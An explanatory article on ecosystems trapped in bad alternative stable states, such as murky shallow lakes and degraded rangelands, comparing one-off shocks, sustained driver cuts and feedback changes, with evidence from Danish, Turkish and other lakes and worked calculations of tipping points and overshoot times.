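# Getting out of a bad stable state: a large shock, sustained removal of the driver, or a change in the feedbacks

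## What keeps a system in a bad state, and three ways out

Some systems can settle into two or more lasting conditions under the same outside circumstances, which ecologists call alternative stable states. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) lists candidates that include shallow lakes, coral reefs, kelp forests, savannas and drylands. The idea matters most to people trying to restore a system, because it may stay in a bad state long after the pressure that pushed it there has eased.

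Managers have tried three ways out of a bad stable state: one strong intervention, a lasting cut in the original pressure, and a change in the processes that now maintain the state. Most full-scale experience comes from lakes, fisheries and rangelands. Groups of AI agents (programs that use language models to act and exchange messages with little human direction) are a newer example of the problem, because they can also settle into a shared pattern that their operators do not want.

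### Two lakes that stayed murky

Lake Væng is a shallow, 16-hectare lake in central Jutland, Denmark. From 1964, a small village discharged wastewater containing phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae, into the lake. The wastewater was diverted in 1981, which was expected to cut phosphorus inflow from 4 to 1.5 grams per square metre of lake per year. But Søndergaard, Lauridsen and colleagues (2017) report in *Repeated Fish Removal to Restore Lakes* that the water stayed turbid. In the summers from 1981 to 1986, a white measuring disc lowered into the lake disappeared at a depth of 60 to 80 centimetres, and cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) dominated the plankton.

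Leftover sewage cannot explain this. Water stays in Lake Væng for only 15 to 25 days, so by 1986 the inflow had replaced all of its water at least seventy times. One could still object that the cut was too small, since groundwater still supplies a fair amount of phosphorus.

That objection has less force at Lake Eymir, near Ankara in Turkey, which took in raw sewage for more than 25 years. Beklioglu, Ince and Tuzun (2003), in *Restoration of the eutrophic Lake Eymir, Turkey, by biomanipulation*, found that diverting the sewage in 1995 cut the phosphorus load by 88 per cent, to about 0.6 grams per square metre a year, close to the suggested level for recovery. Phosphorus in the water fell by half. Yet underwater plants covered only 2.5 per cent of the lake, and a Secchi disc was visible only to about one metre, compared with more than four in the 1940s. Water stays in Eymir for between 1.8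 and 23 years, far longer than in Væng, so old phosphorus may account for part of the delay. Beklioglu and colleagues attributed much of the delay to tench and common carp, which dominated the fish stock.

### The two loops

Fish can have this effect because they are part of a self-reinforcing feedback loop. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes one such loop that keeps water murky and another that keeps it clear.

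In the murky lake, algae and floating mud particles block the light, so plants cannot grow on the bottom. Without plants, waves stir up the bare mud. Zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that graze on algae, also lose their daytime hiding places, and fish eat so many of them that too few remain to keep the algae in check. Fish species that search the mud for food take over, and their digging lifts more particles and nutrients into the water, which darkens it further. Even a seedling that found enough light would struggle to stay rooted in mud that waves and fish keep disturbing.

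In a clear lake, the same links work in the opposite direction and keep the water clear. Light reaches the bottom, so plants grow there. They hold the mud down, take up nutrients, shade the algae and shelter the zooplankton, and some release substances that check algal growth. This clears the water further and gives the plants more light. Scheffer adds that the relative importance of these effects varies considerably from case to case, so a measure that breaks the loop in one lake may have little effect in another.

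A loop reinforces itself, amplifying any change, if the signs of its links multiply to a plus. A link is plus if more of the first thing brings more of the second, and minus if it brings less. For example, plants reduce turbidity and turbidity reduces plants, so both links are minus and their product is plus. Paige and colleagues state the rule formally and cite Soulé's 2003 proof that, leaving aside certain borderline cases, a system of ordinary differential equations with two or more equilibria must contain a self-reinforcing loop.

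A system can have a self-reinforcing loop without having two stable states. Scheffer expects lakes to have two states only at intermediate nutrient levels, because nutrient-poor lakes are rarely turbid and very rich ones usually lose their plants. He thinks two states are unlikely in deep lakes, where plants can occupy only a narrow margin. Some researchers doubt that even shallow lakes have two stable states and attribute the recorded shifts to slow transitions or outside disturbances. The theorem is still useful in practice, because a system with no self-reinforcing loop has no second stable state to get stuck in, so removing the pressure should be enough, given time.

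### A ball in a landscape of valleys

Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, explain the standard terms with a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position represents the system's present condition, such as how murky the water is, and the slope under it shows which way the system is changing. A valley floor is a stable state, because a ball pushed a little way up the side rolls back. The basin of attraction is the whole valley, meaning every position from which the ball would roll to that floor. The threshold is the ridge between two valleys. In the lake, the ridge lies near the turbidity at which plants on the bottom get just too little light.

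The ball in the diagram has no momentum, as Meyer (2015) points out in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*. Its speed at each moment depends only on the slope beneath it, so it can't coast over a low ridge as a real ball might. An intervention that pushes the system just short of the ridge therefore has no lasting effect. Populations in a stable state still rise and fall with the seasons and the weather, which is why Scheffer and Carpenter consider "regime" a better word than "state".

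The shape of the ground depends on drivers, which are outside pressures that people set or that change slowly. The phosphorus that a village sends into a lake is a driver, but the phosphorus already in the water is not strictly one, because plants, mud and fish all alter it. Scheffer and Carpenter require a driver to lie outside the system's own feedback loops, or to change so slowly that one can treat it as fixed. A driver only has to be slow relative to the system it acts on. The Sahara lost its vegetation between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, and even if the collapse took a century, it was fast compared with the change in the Earth's orbit that drove it.

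Suppose the nutrient inflow to a clear lake rises year by year. At first the ground has one valley, the clear one. Then a second, murky valley forms beside it, but the ball stays where it was and the water looks much as before. The clear valley shrinks until a storm could knock the ball across the ridge. At a certain inflow the clear valley vanishes and the ball must roll into the murky one. That level of the driver is a tipping point. Suding and Hobbs (2009), in *Threshold models in restoration and conservation*, call it a threshold, a term that is easily confused with the ridge. The ridge is a condition of the lake, measured by a variable such as turbidity, whereas the tipping point is an amount of inflow.

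Cutting the inflow back to its level just before the collapse brings back the clear valley, but the ball stays in the murky valley until the inflow falls to a second, lower tipping point, where the murky valley vanishes. Ecologists call this gap between the two tipping points hysteresis. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) found that the plant-dominated state in the Dutch Lake Veluwe disappeared when phosphorus in the water (a rough gauge of the inflow) exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only below 0.10.

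The size of the gap varies. Meyer explains that in some lakes the inflow would have to fall below zero before the murky state stopped being stable, so no cut in inflow can clear them. At the other extreme, Suding and Hobbs describe systems that change abruptly at some level of the driver but retrace the same path when the driver reverses, so a sudden collapse does not prove that recovery will be hard.

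### Moving the ball or moving the ground

If a system is pictured as a ball in a valley, a manager can move it to another valley by pushing it over the ridge or by reshaping the landscape until it rolls across without a push. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes both routes for ecosystems in general. Scheffer treats the difference as important for managing lakes. Fish kills, herbicide treatments and heavy storms move the ball without changing the landscape, while a change in nutrient inflow or average water level reshapes it. Mathematically, the push changes the state variables, the quantities that respond quickly to one another, and the reshaping changes the parameters, which govern how they respond. Ecologists also call a short disturbance a pulse and a sustained one a press.

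Both of the 2001 articles use a one-line model that allows a finer division:

dx/dt = a − bx + r f(x)

Here x is the unwanted property, such as the nutrients suspended in algae that make a lake murky, and dx/dt is its rate of change. The driver, a, is the rate at which x is added from outside, for example by nutrients flowing into the lake. The term bx is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, and r f(x) is the rate at which it recycles them into the water. The function f stays near zero while x is small and rises steeply once x passes a certain level. This rise is the simplest form of the self-reinforcing loop, in which a murky lake recycles more nutrients and so stays murky.

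A one-off shock lowers x and leaves everything else unchanged. Removing the driver lowers a and keeps it low. Changing the feedbacks means raising b, lowering r, or altering f so that it starts to climb later or climbs less steeply.

Removing the driver and changing the feedbacks both change how stable the bad state is, but they require different knowledge. To remove the driver, a manager has to know what caused the problem, which can often be learned from the site's history. To change the feedbacks, the manager has to know what maintains the state today, which may have little to do with how it began.

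Reducing the driver and changing the feedbacks can also have different results. Scheffer notes that the model can have more than one stable state only if the steepest slope of *r f(x)* is greater than *b*, a condition that does not depend on the driver, *a*. Lowering *a* can clear the water by taking the lake past the lower tipping point, but the hysteresis remains, and a later rise in *a* can cause another collapse. A large enough fall in *r*, or rise in *b*, leaves only one stable state whatever the value of *a*, though the water may still be murky in that state. With no recycling, *x* settles at *a*/*b*, which is high if the inflow is high.

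### What each strategy looks like in a lake

The one-off shock at Lake Væng was fishing. Between autumn 1986 and summer 1988, a team used nets, traps, trawls and electric currents to remove 4 tonnes of fish, nearly all of it roach and bream. They released the pike and large perch, which prey on other fish. Scheffer and colleagues describe such a removal as "shock therapy". It weakens the murky loop at two links, because fewer fish eat zooplankton and fewer dig in the mud. The phosphorus inflow did not change, and the remaining fish could breed once the fishing stopped. Managers who choose this method are counting on plants to spread enough before the fish recover for the clear-water loop to sustain itself.

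Diverting the village's wastewater five years earlier was an example of removing the driver. Erik Jeppesen and colleagues list other familiar examples, including sewage works that remove phosphorus and wider use of phosphate-free detergents. Such measures help only while people keep them up. They can also work slowly, since chemical and biological resistance inside a lake may delay clear water even when the phosphorus inflow is low enough to limit algae.

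Lake Ormstrup, also in Denmark, illustrates the third strategy. According to Aarhus University's *Lake Ormstrup, Denmark*, people stocked and fed up to 3,000 mallards a year there some 30 to 40 years ago. The lake's phosphorus now comes mainly from a store in the mud, part of which dates from the duck feeding. Because that feeding had already ended, the restoration team instead removed the top 20 centimetres of sediment in 2024, including material that was still supplying the algae. In the model, this lowers r. According to Meyer, dredging can change the curve itself, and so restore clear water to a lake where no cut in inflow could. A gentler method leaves the mud in place. At Lyngsø, a Danish lake of 9.6 hectares, restorers combined fish removal with a product that binds phosphorus, according to *Pelagic niche shift by fishes following restorations of a eutrophic lake* (2024).

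A manager can also strengthen the loop that supports the good state, which Paige and colleagues recommend alongside disrupting the one that supports the bad. At Lake Eymir, a ban on licensed angling, which had mostly taken pike, began in May 1998. A larger pike population keeps eating other fish year after year, so a standing ban like this changes the feedbacks, even though its immediate target is fish, as it was for the nets at Lake Væng. Which strategy a measure belongs to depends on whether it changes only the fast-moving parts of the system, such as this year's fish and algae, or the slower processes and stores that determine where those parts settle. The duration of the work is a poor guide, because dredging happens once, as a shock does, but alters a store of phosphorus in the mud that builds up and drains over decades.

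## Checking whether the bad state is really stable

A one-off shock can have a lasting effect only if the system has a second stable state to move into. If the one-line lake model has only one stable state, the lake gains and loses nutrients equally fast at just one value of *x*. Removing algae or fish may lower *x* for a few years, but inflow, losses and recycling then return it to that value. Only a lasting change in those conditions will keep it lower. A manager who doesn't check for a second stable state may repeat the shock every few years, wrongly concluding each time that it was too small.

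A diagram of the feedback loops cannot settle the matter. Paige and colleagues demonstrate this with two species that compete while a trickle of both keeps arriving from outside:

dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁ − cN₂) + γ

dN₂/dt = N₂(1 − cN₁ − N₂) + γ

N₁ and N₂ are the two populations, c is the strength of competition between them and γ is the rate of arrival. Each species suppresses the other, so the feedback loop has two negative links and reinforces itself. With c = 2 and γ = 0.1, there are two stable states, each dominated by a different species. With c = 0.5, the links are still negative, but the populations settle into the same mixture wherever they start. Whether the loop can trap the system depends on its strength, which has to be measured.

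The clearest test would hold every outside condition constant, start copies of the system from different points, and follow each until it settles. Lakes and rangelands are usually too large for this, so managers have to rely on weaker evidence.

### Slow recovery after a driver cut

The easiest way to get evidence is to wait after a cut in the driver. If the bad condition persists, as at Lake Væng and Lake Eymir, the system is not simply following the driver from year to year. But it may persist because the cut was too small, because a legacy store (material left from the bad period, such as phosphorus in the mud) is still feeding the algae, or because the animals and plants are slow to respond. Long-term studies of shallow lakes have found delays of 10 to 15 years before fish and underwater plants respond to a change in nutrients. Five murky years at Væng are too few to exclude such a delay,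 because fish or mud from the polluted period can keep a lake turbid long after fresh water has replaced the sewage.

Hysteresis is stronger evidence, because showing it requires a record of both the collapse and the recovery, which exists for Lake Veluwe. For lakes on the Yangtze floodplain, *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier comparison of many lakes that put the collapse of underwater plants at 0.08 to 0.12 milligrams of phosphorus per litre and their recovery at 0.04 to 0.06.

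A slow response can look like hysteresis, though. Take a system with only one stable state, dx/dt = a − bx, and let the driver a rise by v per year and later fall at the same rate. After a while x trails the driver by 1/b years in both directions, so it passes any given level at two driver values 2v/b apart. Suppose plants take ten years to respond and phosphorus changes by 0.005 milligrams per litre per year. The lag alone then produces a gap of 0.10 milligrams per litre, as wide as the one at Lake Veluwe. A manager can check for this by holding the driver steady partway through the recovery. If the system keeps improving, lag accounts for at least part of the gap.

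Few records are long enough to meet a strict standard. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes* lists five conditions for inferring that a lake has crossed between two stable states. The shift must be abrupt, self-reinforcing feedbacks must cause it, and the driver must have changed only gradually. The measurements must also form two clusters and show hysteresis. Lake Sanabria in Spain meets some of these conditions, assuming that the driver is the time the lake takes to renew its water and that the feedback runs through nutrient recycling. The second cluster is only starting to appear, because periods of high chlorophyll (a green pigment used to gauge algae) have been short. A proper test for hysteresis would need a longer record, with several swings between wet and dry years.

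### Two clusters in data from many sites

Researchers who lack a long record of one site often compare many sites at one time. If each of several hundred lakes has settled into one of two stable states, a histogram of their condition should have two peaks, with few lakes near the threshold between them. Paige and colleagues note that this assumes the sites share the same general environment, include examples from both basins of attraction, and have each had time to settle.

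These assumptions often fail. Hidden differences between sites can produce two humps even when each site has only one possible state, and sites that are still changing can fill in the dip between two real humps. Satellite data show such a split in the tropics, where areas with intermediate rainfall tend to have either closed forest or open savanna, with little in between. Critics attribute the split to differences in the local environment. Other researchers argue that the two states are more widespread than the split suggests, because vegetation also affects the climate.

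The largest test of this kind on lakes went against the theory. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,986 summer averages of phosphorus, nitrogen and chlorophyll. According to the table they reissued in *Author Correction*, the data came from 902 lakes, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the United States, with a mean depth of 1.2 metres. The team reasoned that weather and fish numbers add noise to any single summer's data, and that averaging several years should remove much of it. Averaging should then separate the points into two clouds if lakes have two states, or tighten them around a single line if they have one.

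They first tested whether their method could tell these cases apart by running it on simulated data. In the version without alternative states, every lake followed one line, with 40 micrograms of chlorophyll per litre for each milligram of nitrogen. In the version with two states, a third of the data followed that line and a third followed a higher, steeper one, starting at 50 micrograms and rising by 120 for each milligram. The remaining third came from lakes that could switch partway through their record. They added random noise to match the scatter in the real measurements. In further versions, they varied how common the two states were.

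The team then used three diagnostics:

- **Fit:** how much of the variation in chlorophyll a single nutrient line explains (R²). With two states, this should not improve as the averages cover more years.
- **Residuals:** the distances of the points from that line. With two states, they should split increasingly into two groups.
- **Distribution of chlorophyll:** with two states, this should develop two humps.

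In the invented data, the diagnostics separated the two cases when the averages covered several years, but single summers were inconclusive. The real lakes behaved like the invented lakes without alternative states. The fit improved with longer averages, and nutrients explained over 80 per cent of the variation in five-year means. The residuals and the chlorophyll values each still had a single peak. Only 99 lakes had records long enough for five-year means. The team resampled these up to 1,000 times, taking one mean per lake so that the best-monitored lakes would not dominate, and compared the results with single summers from the same lakes.

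In the press release *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study*, Daniel Graeber, the study's last author, argued that adding predatory fish or making similar changes to the food web cannot stabilise a shallow lake in the long term, because there is no second stable state to hold it. He concluded that the only lasting remedy is to cut nutrient inputs consistently.

### What the pooled data leave open

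The result is good evidence against a common version of the theory, in which most shallow lakes could be either clear or murky over a wide range of nutrient levels. It is weaker evidence about any particular lake.

Davidson and colleagues repeated the analysis for a middle range of nutrients, where Scheffer expects the two states to occur, and again saw no sign of two groups. However, only 27 lakes in that range had five-year means, and the uncertainty was larger. The two states in their main simulation were also far apart. At 1.6 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, the average for the real lakes, chlorophyll is 64 micrograms on one line and 242 on the other. A method that detects a difference that large at every nutrient level could still miss a smaller one that occurs only in the middle of the range.

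The choice of nutrient measure matters more. In the theory, the driver is the inflow of nutrients, but Davidson and colleagues compared chlorophyll with nutrients in the water, which include those inside the algae. When a lake turns murky at constant inflow, chlorophyll and nutrients in the water both tend to rise, so the lake may move further along the same line relating the two. Clear and murky lakes could then share one line even if each had two possible states at its own inflow. The distribution of chlorophyll might still have two peaks among lakes with similar inflows, but a sample that runs from very nutrient-poor to very nutrient-rich lakes would blur them. Comparing chlorophyll with measured inflows would be a fairer test.

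Another possibility is that the two states differ more in plants than in algae. Yu and colleagues surveyed 226 sites in nine lakes on the Yunnan Plateau in China and found underwater plants at 74 of them. When they plotted chlorophyll against nutrients, sites with and without plants fell along much the same line, as expected from Davidson's results. But the amount of plant material formed two overlapping branches when they plotted it against turbidity multiplied by water depth, or against the ratio of Secchi depth (the depth at which a Secchi disc disappears) to water depth. They estimated that plants collapse at a ratio of 0.06 and recover at 0.53. Between those ratios, a site could have plants or lack them.

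This shows that a single chlorophyll line does not rule out two states defined by plants, but it does not show that those states exist. The team made only one survey, in October and November 2021, so it did not observe any site collapsing or recovering. Waves or the type of lake bed might explain why plants grew at one site and not at another with the same light. Most of the lakes were also much deeper than the Danish ones. The numbers are hard to apply elsewhere, since earlier work on the Yangtze lakes put the collapse at a ratio of 0.45.

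Other analyses also suggest that the answer depends on the lake and on what researchers measure. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* classified the changes in nine lakes with long monitoring records. Many shifts that ecologists had accepted as sudden regime changes did not qualify as jumps between alternative states, and levels of the food web differed in how they responded. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, review the dispute and report both the two-state account and the linear multi-year result. They note that whether a lake has two states may depend on its depth profile, how well its water mixes and how much its surroundings fluctuate. Some lakes swing regularly between clear and murky because the plants that keep the water clear also build up nutrients, which the mud later releases.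 Neither condition would be stable in such a lake, and a five-year average would mix its clear and murky years.

Graeber's conclusion about fish therefore has firmer support as practical advice than as a general law. Davidson and colleagues point to monitoring and sediment records in which the benefits of fish removal faded within about five to ten years where nutrients stayed high. The two-state theory predicts the same for a lake whose nutrient inflow is so high that only the murky state exists. Both accounts support cutting nutrients, but they differ on what removing fish adds once the inflow is low enough for the lake to stay clear. Removing fish only speeds up a recovery that would happen anyway if the lake has one stable state, but it may be the only thing that gets the lake out of the murky state if there are two.

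### A push that holds

A manager can get more direct evidence by pushing part of the system out of its present state and seeing whether it returns. If a bay or a fenced plot stays in the better condition after the work stops, while similar places nearby stay bad, it is much more plausible that the system has two stable states. A return to the bad condition is harder to interpret, because the push may have been too small to cross the threshold between the two states. Water, fish or seeds from the surrounding area can also undo a change that would have lasted over a larger area.

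The same test works in the other direction, from good to bad. *A test of critical thresholds and their indicators in a desertification-prone ecosystem* (Bestelmeyer, Duniway and colleagues, 2013) applied it to a textbook case of a supposed trap, the Chihuahuan Desert grassland of New Mexico. Heavy grazing there has helped to turn stands of black grama grass into mesquite shrubland with eroding bare soil. The usual explanation is that once grass cover falls below a threshold, wind and erosion keep killing the remaining plants even after the cattle leave. The researchers compared this with a simpler explanation, that grazing alone holds the grass down and the surviving plants recover once it stops.

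The team fenced 18 paddocks of half a hectare each. Six were left ungrazed, six had cattle in summer and six had cattle in winter. The team also removed the shrubs from three paddocks in each group. Between 1996 and 2000 the cattle went in four times, and each time they ate 65 to 80 per cent of the grass above ground within a day and a half, more than twice the recommended level. In some paddocks the grazing reduced the grass to about the worst condition seen in the surrounding area.

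Between 2002 and 2009, with no further grazing, the grass spread in all three groups, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The largest was 3.3 percentage points of ground cover, with a standard error of 2.3. On average, four severe shocks had not pushed the grassland past a threshold. The paddock with the least grass in 2002 had still not regained its original cover by 2009, which Bestelmeyer and colleagues take as a possible sign that a threshold was near. But among the grazed paddocks, each extra percentage point of cover left in 2002 went with roughly one more point gained by 2009, so a nearly bare paddock would recover slowly even if no threshold were near.

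Rainfall in 2006 was close to a record high, which may have helped the grass in this experiment, and half a hectare may be too small to show the erosion that happens across a whole landscape. The team also started from grassland, so the result does not show that long-established shrubland would recover if the cattle left.

### How long to watch

Any of these results can mislead if the observation ends too soon. Suding and Hobbs cite a rule from ecological theory that a state counts as stable only if it lasts longer than the lifespan of any individual in it. Otherwise, the same old fish or shrubs may be surviving in conditions where they could not replace themselves. For long-lived species, this means decades of observation. The observation must also be long enough for stores to change. In a lake like Væng, its length depends on the mud, which changes more slowly than the water or the fish.

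Some systems also linger in a condition that is no longer stable. Ecologists call this a long transient, meaning a slow return that looks like a stable state to anyone who watches for too short a time. The lake model shows how it can arise. Suppose a manager cuts the inflow *a* to slightly below *a*\*, the lower tipping point. The murky valley has vanished, but the ground where it lay is still almost flat. Close to *x*\*, the value of *x* at which the valley disappeared, the model reduces to

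dx/dt ≈ −(a\* − a) − k(x − x\*)²

where k measures how sharply the recycling curve bends. The lake needs a time of about π/√(k(a\* − a)) to cross the flat stretch. If the inflow ends up only a quarter as far below the tipping point, the wait doubles. A cut that was just large enough can therefore look like a failure for years.

Clear water can linger in the same way. Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for about seven years after fish were removed, despite very high nutrient levels, so even a shock that seems to have worked needs long-term monitoring.

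Many managed places will never pass the lifespan test, because fires, floods or new species arrive before anything settles. Suding and Hobbs therefore ask managers for evidence they can realistically collect. Monitoring may show an abrupt change while the driver changed only gradually, or a survey may find a sharp vegetation boundary where soil and terrain have none. In Mongolia, surveys along grazing gradients at ten sites found that plant composition changed little up to a critical level of grazing, then changed sharply. This pattern is a reason to take thresholds seriously, but it does not show whether the plants would return once grazing fell back to that level. Small plot trials can then identify which process is blocking recovery.

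### The cost of each mistake

Suding and Hobbs wrote their review partly to warn that managers were adopting threshold models faster than anyone was testing them. Few of the studies they reviewed used statistical tools to check whether a threshold model fitted, and virtually all relied at least partly on observation or expert opinion. For rangelands, experts at a workshop often draw up a flowchart with more than ten states and even more transitions between them.

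Managers who mistake a long transient for a trap pay for an unnecessary intervention. In the New Mexico experiment, grass recovered no faster where the team had removed the shrubs than where it had left them, so a rancher who cleared land because he assumed it was trapped would have gained little. The mistake is hard to discover afterwards because the system improves and people credit the intervention. The worst form of this mistake is to decide that reducing the driver has failed and ease the reduction while it is still working.

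If managers mistake a stable bad state for a temporary one, they will wait for a recovery that won't happen. After people eliminated wolves from the Yellowstone area around 1920, elk ate so much willow that beavers disappeared, and without beaver dams the streams no longer suited willows. Suding and Hobbs report that the willows did not recover even after the wolves returned and elk numbers fell. They recommend restoring the water conditions directly, with dams or beavers, while also reducing browsing. Waiting can also make repair harder. In a murky lake, for example, the seeds of underwater plants may become buried too deep to sprout.

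Because the two cases are hard to tell apart, Paige and colleagues advise managers to work out what each action would do in both. A sustained cut in the driver helps either way. An expensive shock is worthwhile only if there is a trap, so it makes sense to test it first on a small area, leave a similar area nearby untouched, and monitor both for longer than the slowest store or the longest-lived species takes to turn over. If something that recovery depends on, such as the last seed bank, would be lost during the wait, acting early on weak evidence is the smaller risk.

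## Calculating how large a shock or driver cut must be

A manager who has good reason to think a lake is trapped still has to decide how many fish to remove, or how far to cut the nutrient inflow and for how long. The ball and the valleys show only that some minimum exists. To see how big it is, and how the minimum for one measure depends on the other, it helps to work with an equation simple enough to solve. Meyer uses this one to illustrate resilience:

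dx/dt = μ + x − x³

The condition of the system is x. Positive values are good and negative values are bad, the reverse of the earlier lake model, where x was the nutrients in the water. The driver is μ, and a higher μ means less pressure, so cutting the nutrient inflow raises μ. The middle term, x, is the self-reinforcing loop, which pushes the system further from zero in either direction. The last term, −x³, keeps x from growing without limit. The units are arbitrary, so the numbers below are useful for their proportions, not as physical measurements such as tonnes of fish.

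### Where the tipping points lie

The system rests wherever dx/dt is zero, which means μ = x³ − x. Plotted with μ along the bottom and x up the side, this is an S-shaped curve. It turns back on itself where the slope of x³ − x is zero:

3x² − 1 = 0, so x = ±1/√3 ≈ ±0.577

Putting x = −0.577 into μ = x³ − x gives μ = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385, and x = +0.577 gives μ ≈ −0.385. Between these two tipping points the equation has three resting points. The lowest is the bad state, the highest is the good state, and the middle one is the threshold. At μ ≈ 0.385 the threshold meets the bad state and both disappear, leaving only the good state. The threshold and the good state disappear in the same way at μ ≈ −0.385, leaving only the bad state.

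### The smallest shock that works

A one-off shock has to move x from the bad state to just beyond the threshold. Solving the cubic for several values of μ gives this distance for each value.

| μ | Bad state | Threshold | Good state | Smallest shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | none | none | no shock lasts |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
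| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | −0.71 | −0.43 | 1.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 1.16 | none needed |

Suppose a lake starts at μ = −0.2. To clear it by cutting the driver alone, the manager has to raise μ by 0.585. A cut about a third of that size reduces the necessary shock by 23 per cent, and a cut about two thirds of that size nearly halves it. Neither cut would clear the lake by itself, and the manager would see little change in the water, since even the larger cut moves x only from −1.09 to −0.88.

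Each further cut in the driver also reduces the required shock by more as the driver approaches the tipping point. Near that point, the smallest shock that works is about 1.52 times the square root of the remaining distance, so closing three quarters of the distance halves the shock. Cutting the driver also makes the recovery safer. A setback of 0.67 would push a recovered lake back over the threshold at μ = −0.2, but at μ = 0.2 it would take a setback of 1.30. *Short-term decisions in lake restoration have long-term consequences for water quality* (2021) likewise favours combined measures, based on simulations of a shallow lake in which single measures may delay recovery or miss the target.

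A shock of exactly the minimum size would leave the system on the threshold, where almost nothing pushes it either way. At μ = 0, a system that lands 0.1 beyond the threshold takes about 3.0 time units to reach x = 0.9. One that lands 0.01 beyond it takes about 5.3, and in the meantime a small setback could push it back across the threshold.

The speed of removal matters too, because the system drifts back while the work is going on. At μ = 0, removing fish at a steady rate e has the same effect in the equation as raising μ by e. If e is below 0.385, the system stalls before the threshold, however long removal continues and however large the total catch. At e = 0.6, reaching the threshold takes 3.2 time units and a total effort of 1.9. At e = 0.4, it takes 17.3 time units and a total effort of 6.9. An instantaneous shock would need a total effort of only 1.0.

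### How long a driver cut must last

Once μ passes 0.385 the bad state no longer exists, but the system still needs time to leave the place where it was. Call the distance past the tipping point ε, and measure x from the point where the bad state vanished by setting y = x + 1/√3. The equation becomes

dy/dt = ε + √3 y² − y³

Near y = 0 the last term is tiny. Without it, the time needed to pass through the slow region is

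∫ dy/(ε + √3 y²) = π/√(√3 ε)

with the integral running from minus to plus infinity. This is the formula for a long transient given earlier, with k = √3. It gives 19.4 time units at μ = 0.4 and 5.1 at μ = 0.6. Integrating the full equation from x = −1 to x = +1 gives 18.9 and 4.4, so the approximation is good close to the tipping point and about a sixth too long at the deeper cut.

The driver cut only has to last until x crosses the threshold that will apply once the driver returns to its usual level. The system will then continue to the good state even if the cut ends. The table, calculated from the full equation, shows the shortest cut that works if the manager imposes and lifts it suddenly.

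| μ during the cut | Passage time from the formula | Shortest cut if μ is otherwise 0 | Shortest cut if μ is otherwise −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Time units can be roughly converted into years. At μ = 0, a small disturbance to the bad state shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in half a time unit. If that takes a year in a particular lake, one time unit is two years. A cut to μ = 0.4 would then have to last about 35 years, and a cut to μ = 0.6 about six years. If the driver will eventually return to a level below −0.385, no temporary cut can work, because the good state does not exist at that level.

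Most research on this question comes from climate science, where the aim is to cross a tipping point briefly without causing a shift. The same mathematics applies when the shift is wanted. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) used simple models of four parts of the climate system, including the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. It put the circulation's tipping point at 4°C of global warming. In one run, warming exceeded this by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The flow fell from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres per second and stayed weak. In another, warming exceeded the tipping point by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the flow recovered. A manager who wants the system to shift can therefore succeed with a modest cut in the driver past the tipping point, if it lasts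 long enough, even where a deeper but shorter cut would fail.

The four modeled systems also differed greatly in how fast they changed. The ice cap and the ocean circulation could stay past their tipping points for centuries and still return, but the monsoon and the Amazon forest could do so for decades at most. By the same logic, the driver must be cut for longer in a lake whose condition depends on slowly changing mud than in one where only the algae must respond.

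A formula for driver changes that rise and fall smoothly comes from Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. If the driver follows a parabola near its peak and changes slowly, the system avoids the shift as long as

d R t² ≤ 16

where R is the furthest the driver goes past the tipping point, t is the time it spends there, and d measures how quickly the system responds nearby. In their simple model of the Indian monsoon, the driver could exceed its tipping point by 0.005 for about 30 years or by 0.02 for about 15. Four times the excess halves the time.

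For the cubic, d is 4√3. A manager who gradually raises μ to a peak of 0.4 and then gradually lowers it must keep it past the tipping point for about 12.4 time units. This is less than the 17.3 for a sudden cut, because the system is already on the edge of the valley when μ crosses the tipping point. However, the gradual cut takes longer overall, about 64 time units for a parabola that starts and ends at μ = 0.

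The inverse-square law fails for deep cuts. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, solved the case of a sudden cut exactly, keeping only the squared term. In the notation used here, the shortest cut that works lasts

(2/√(√3 ε)) × arctan √(m/ε)

where m is the distance from the driver's usual level to the tipping point. For a driver that is usually at μ = 0 this gives 17.0 and 3.0 time units, close to the 17.3 and 3.2 from the full cubic. When ε is small, the arctangent is close to π/2 and the formula reduces to the passage time. When ε is large, doubling the depth of the cut roughly halves the time, whereas under the inverse-square law it would save only 29 per cent. For people trying to protect the climate this is bad news, since large excursions become dangerous sooner than the older law suggests. For a manager trying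 to leave a bad state, it is a reason to prefer a deep, short cut if one is affordable.

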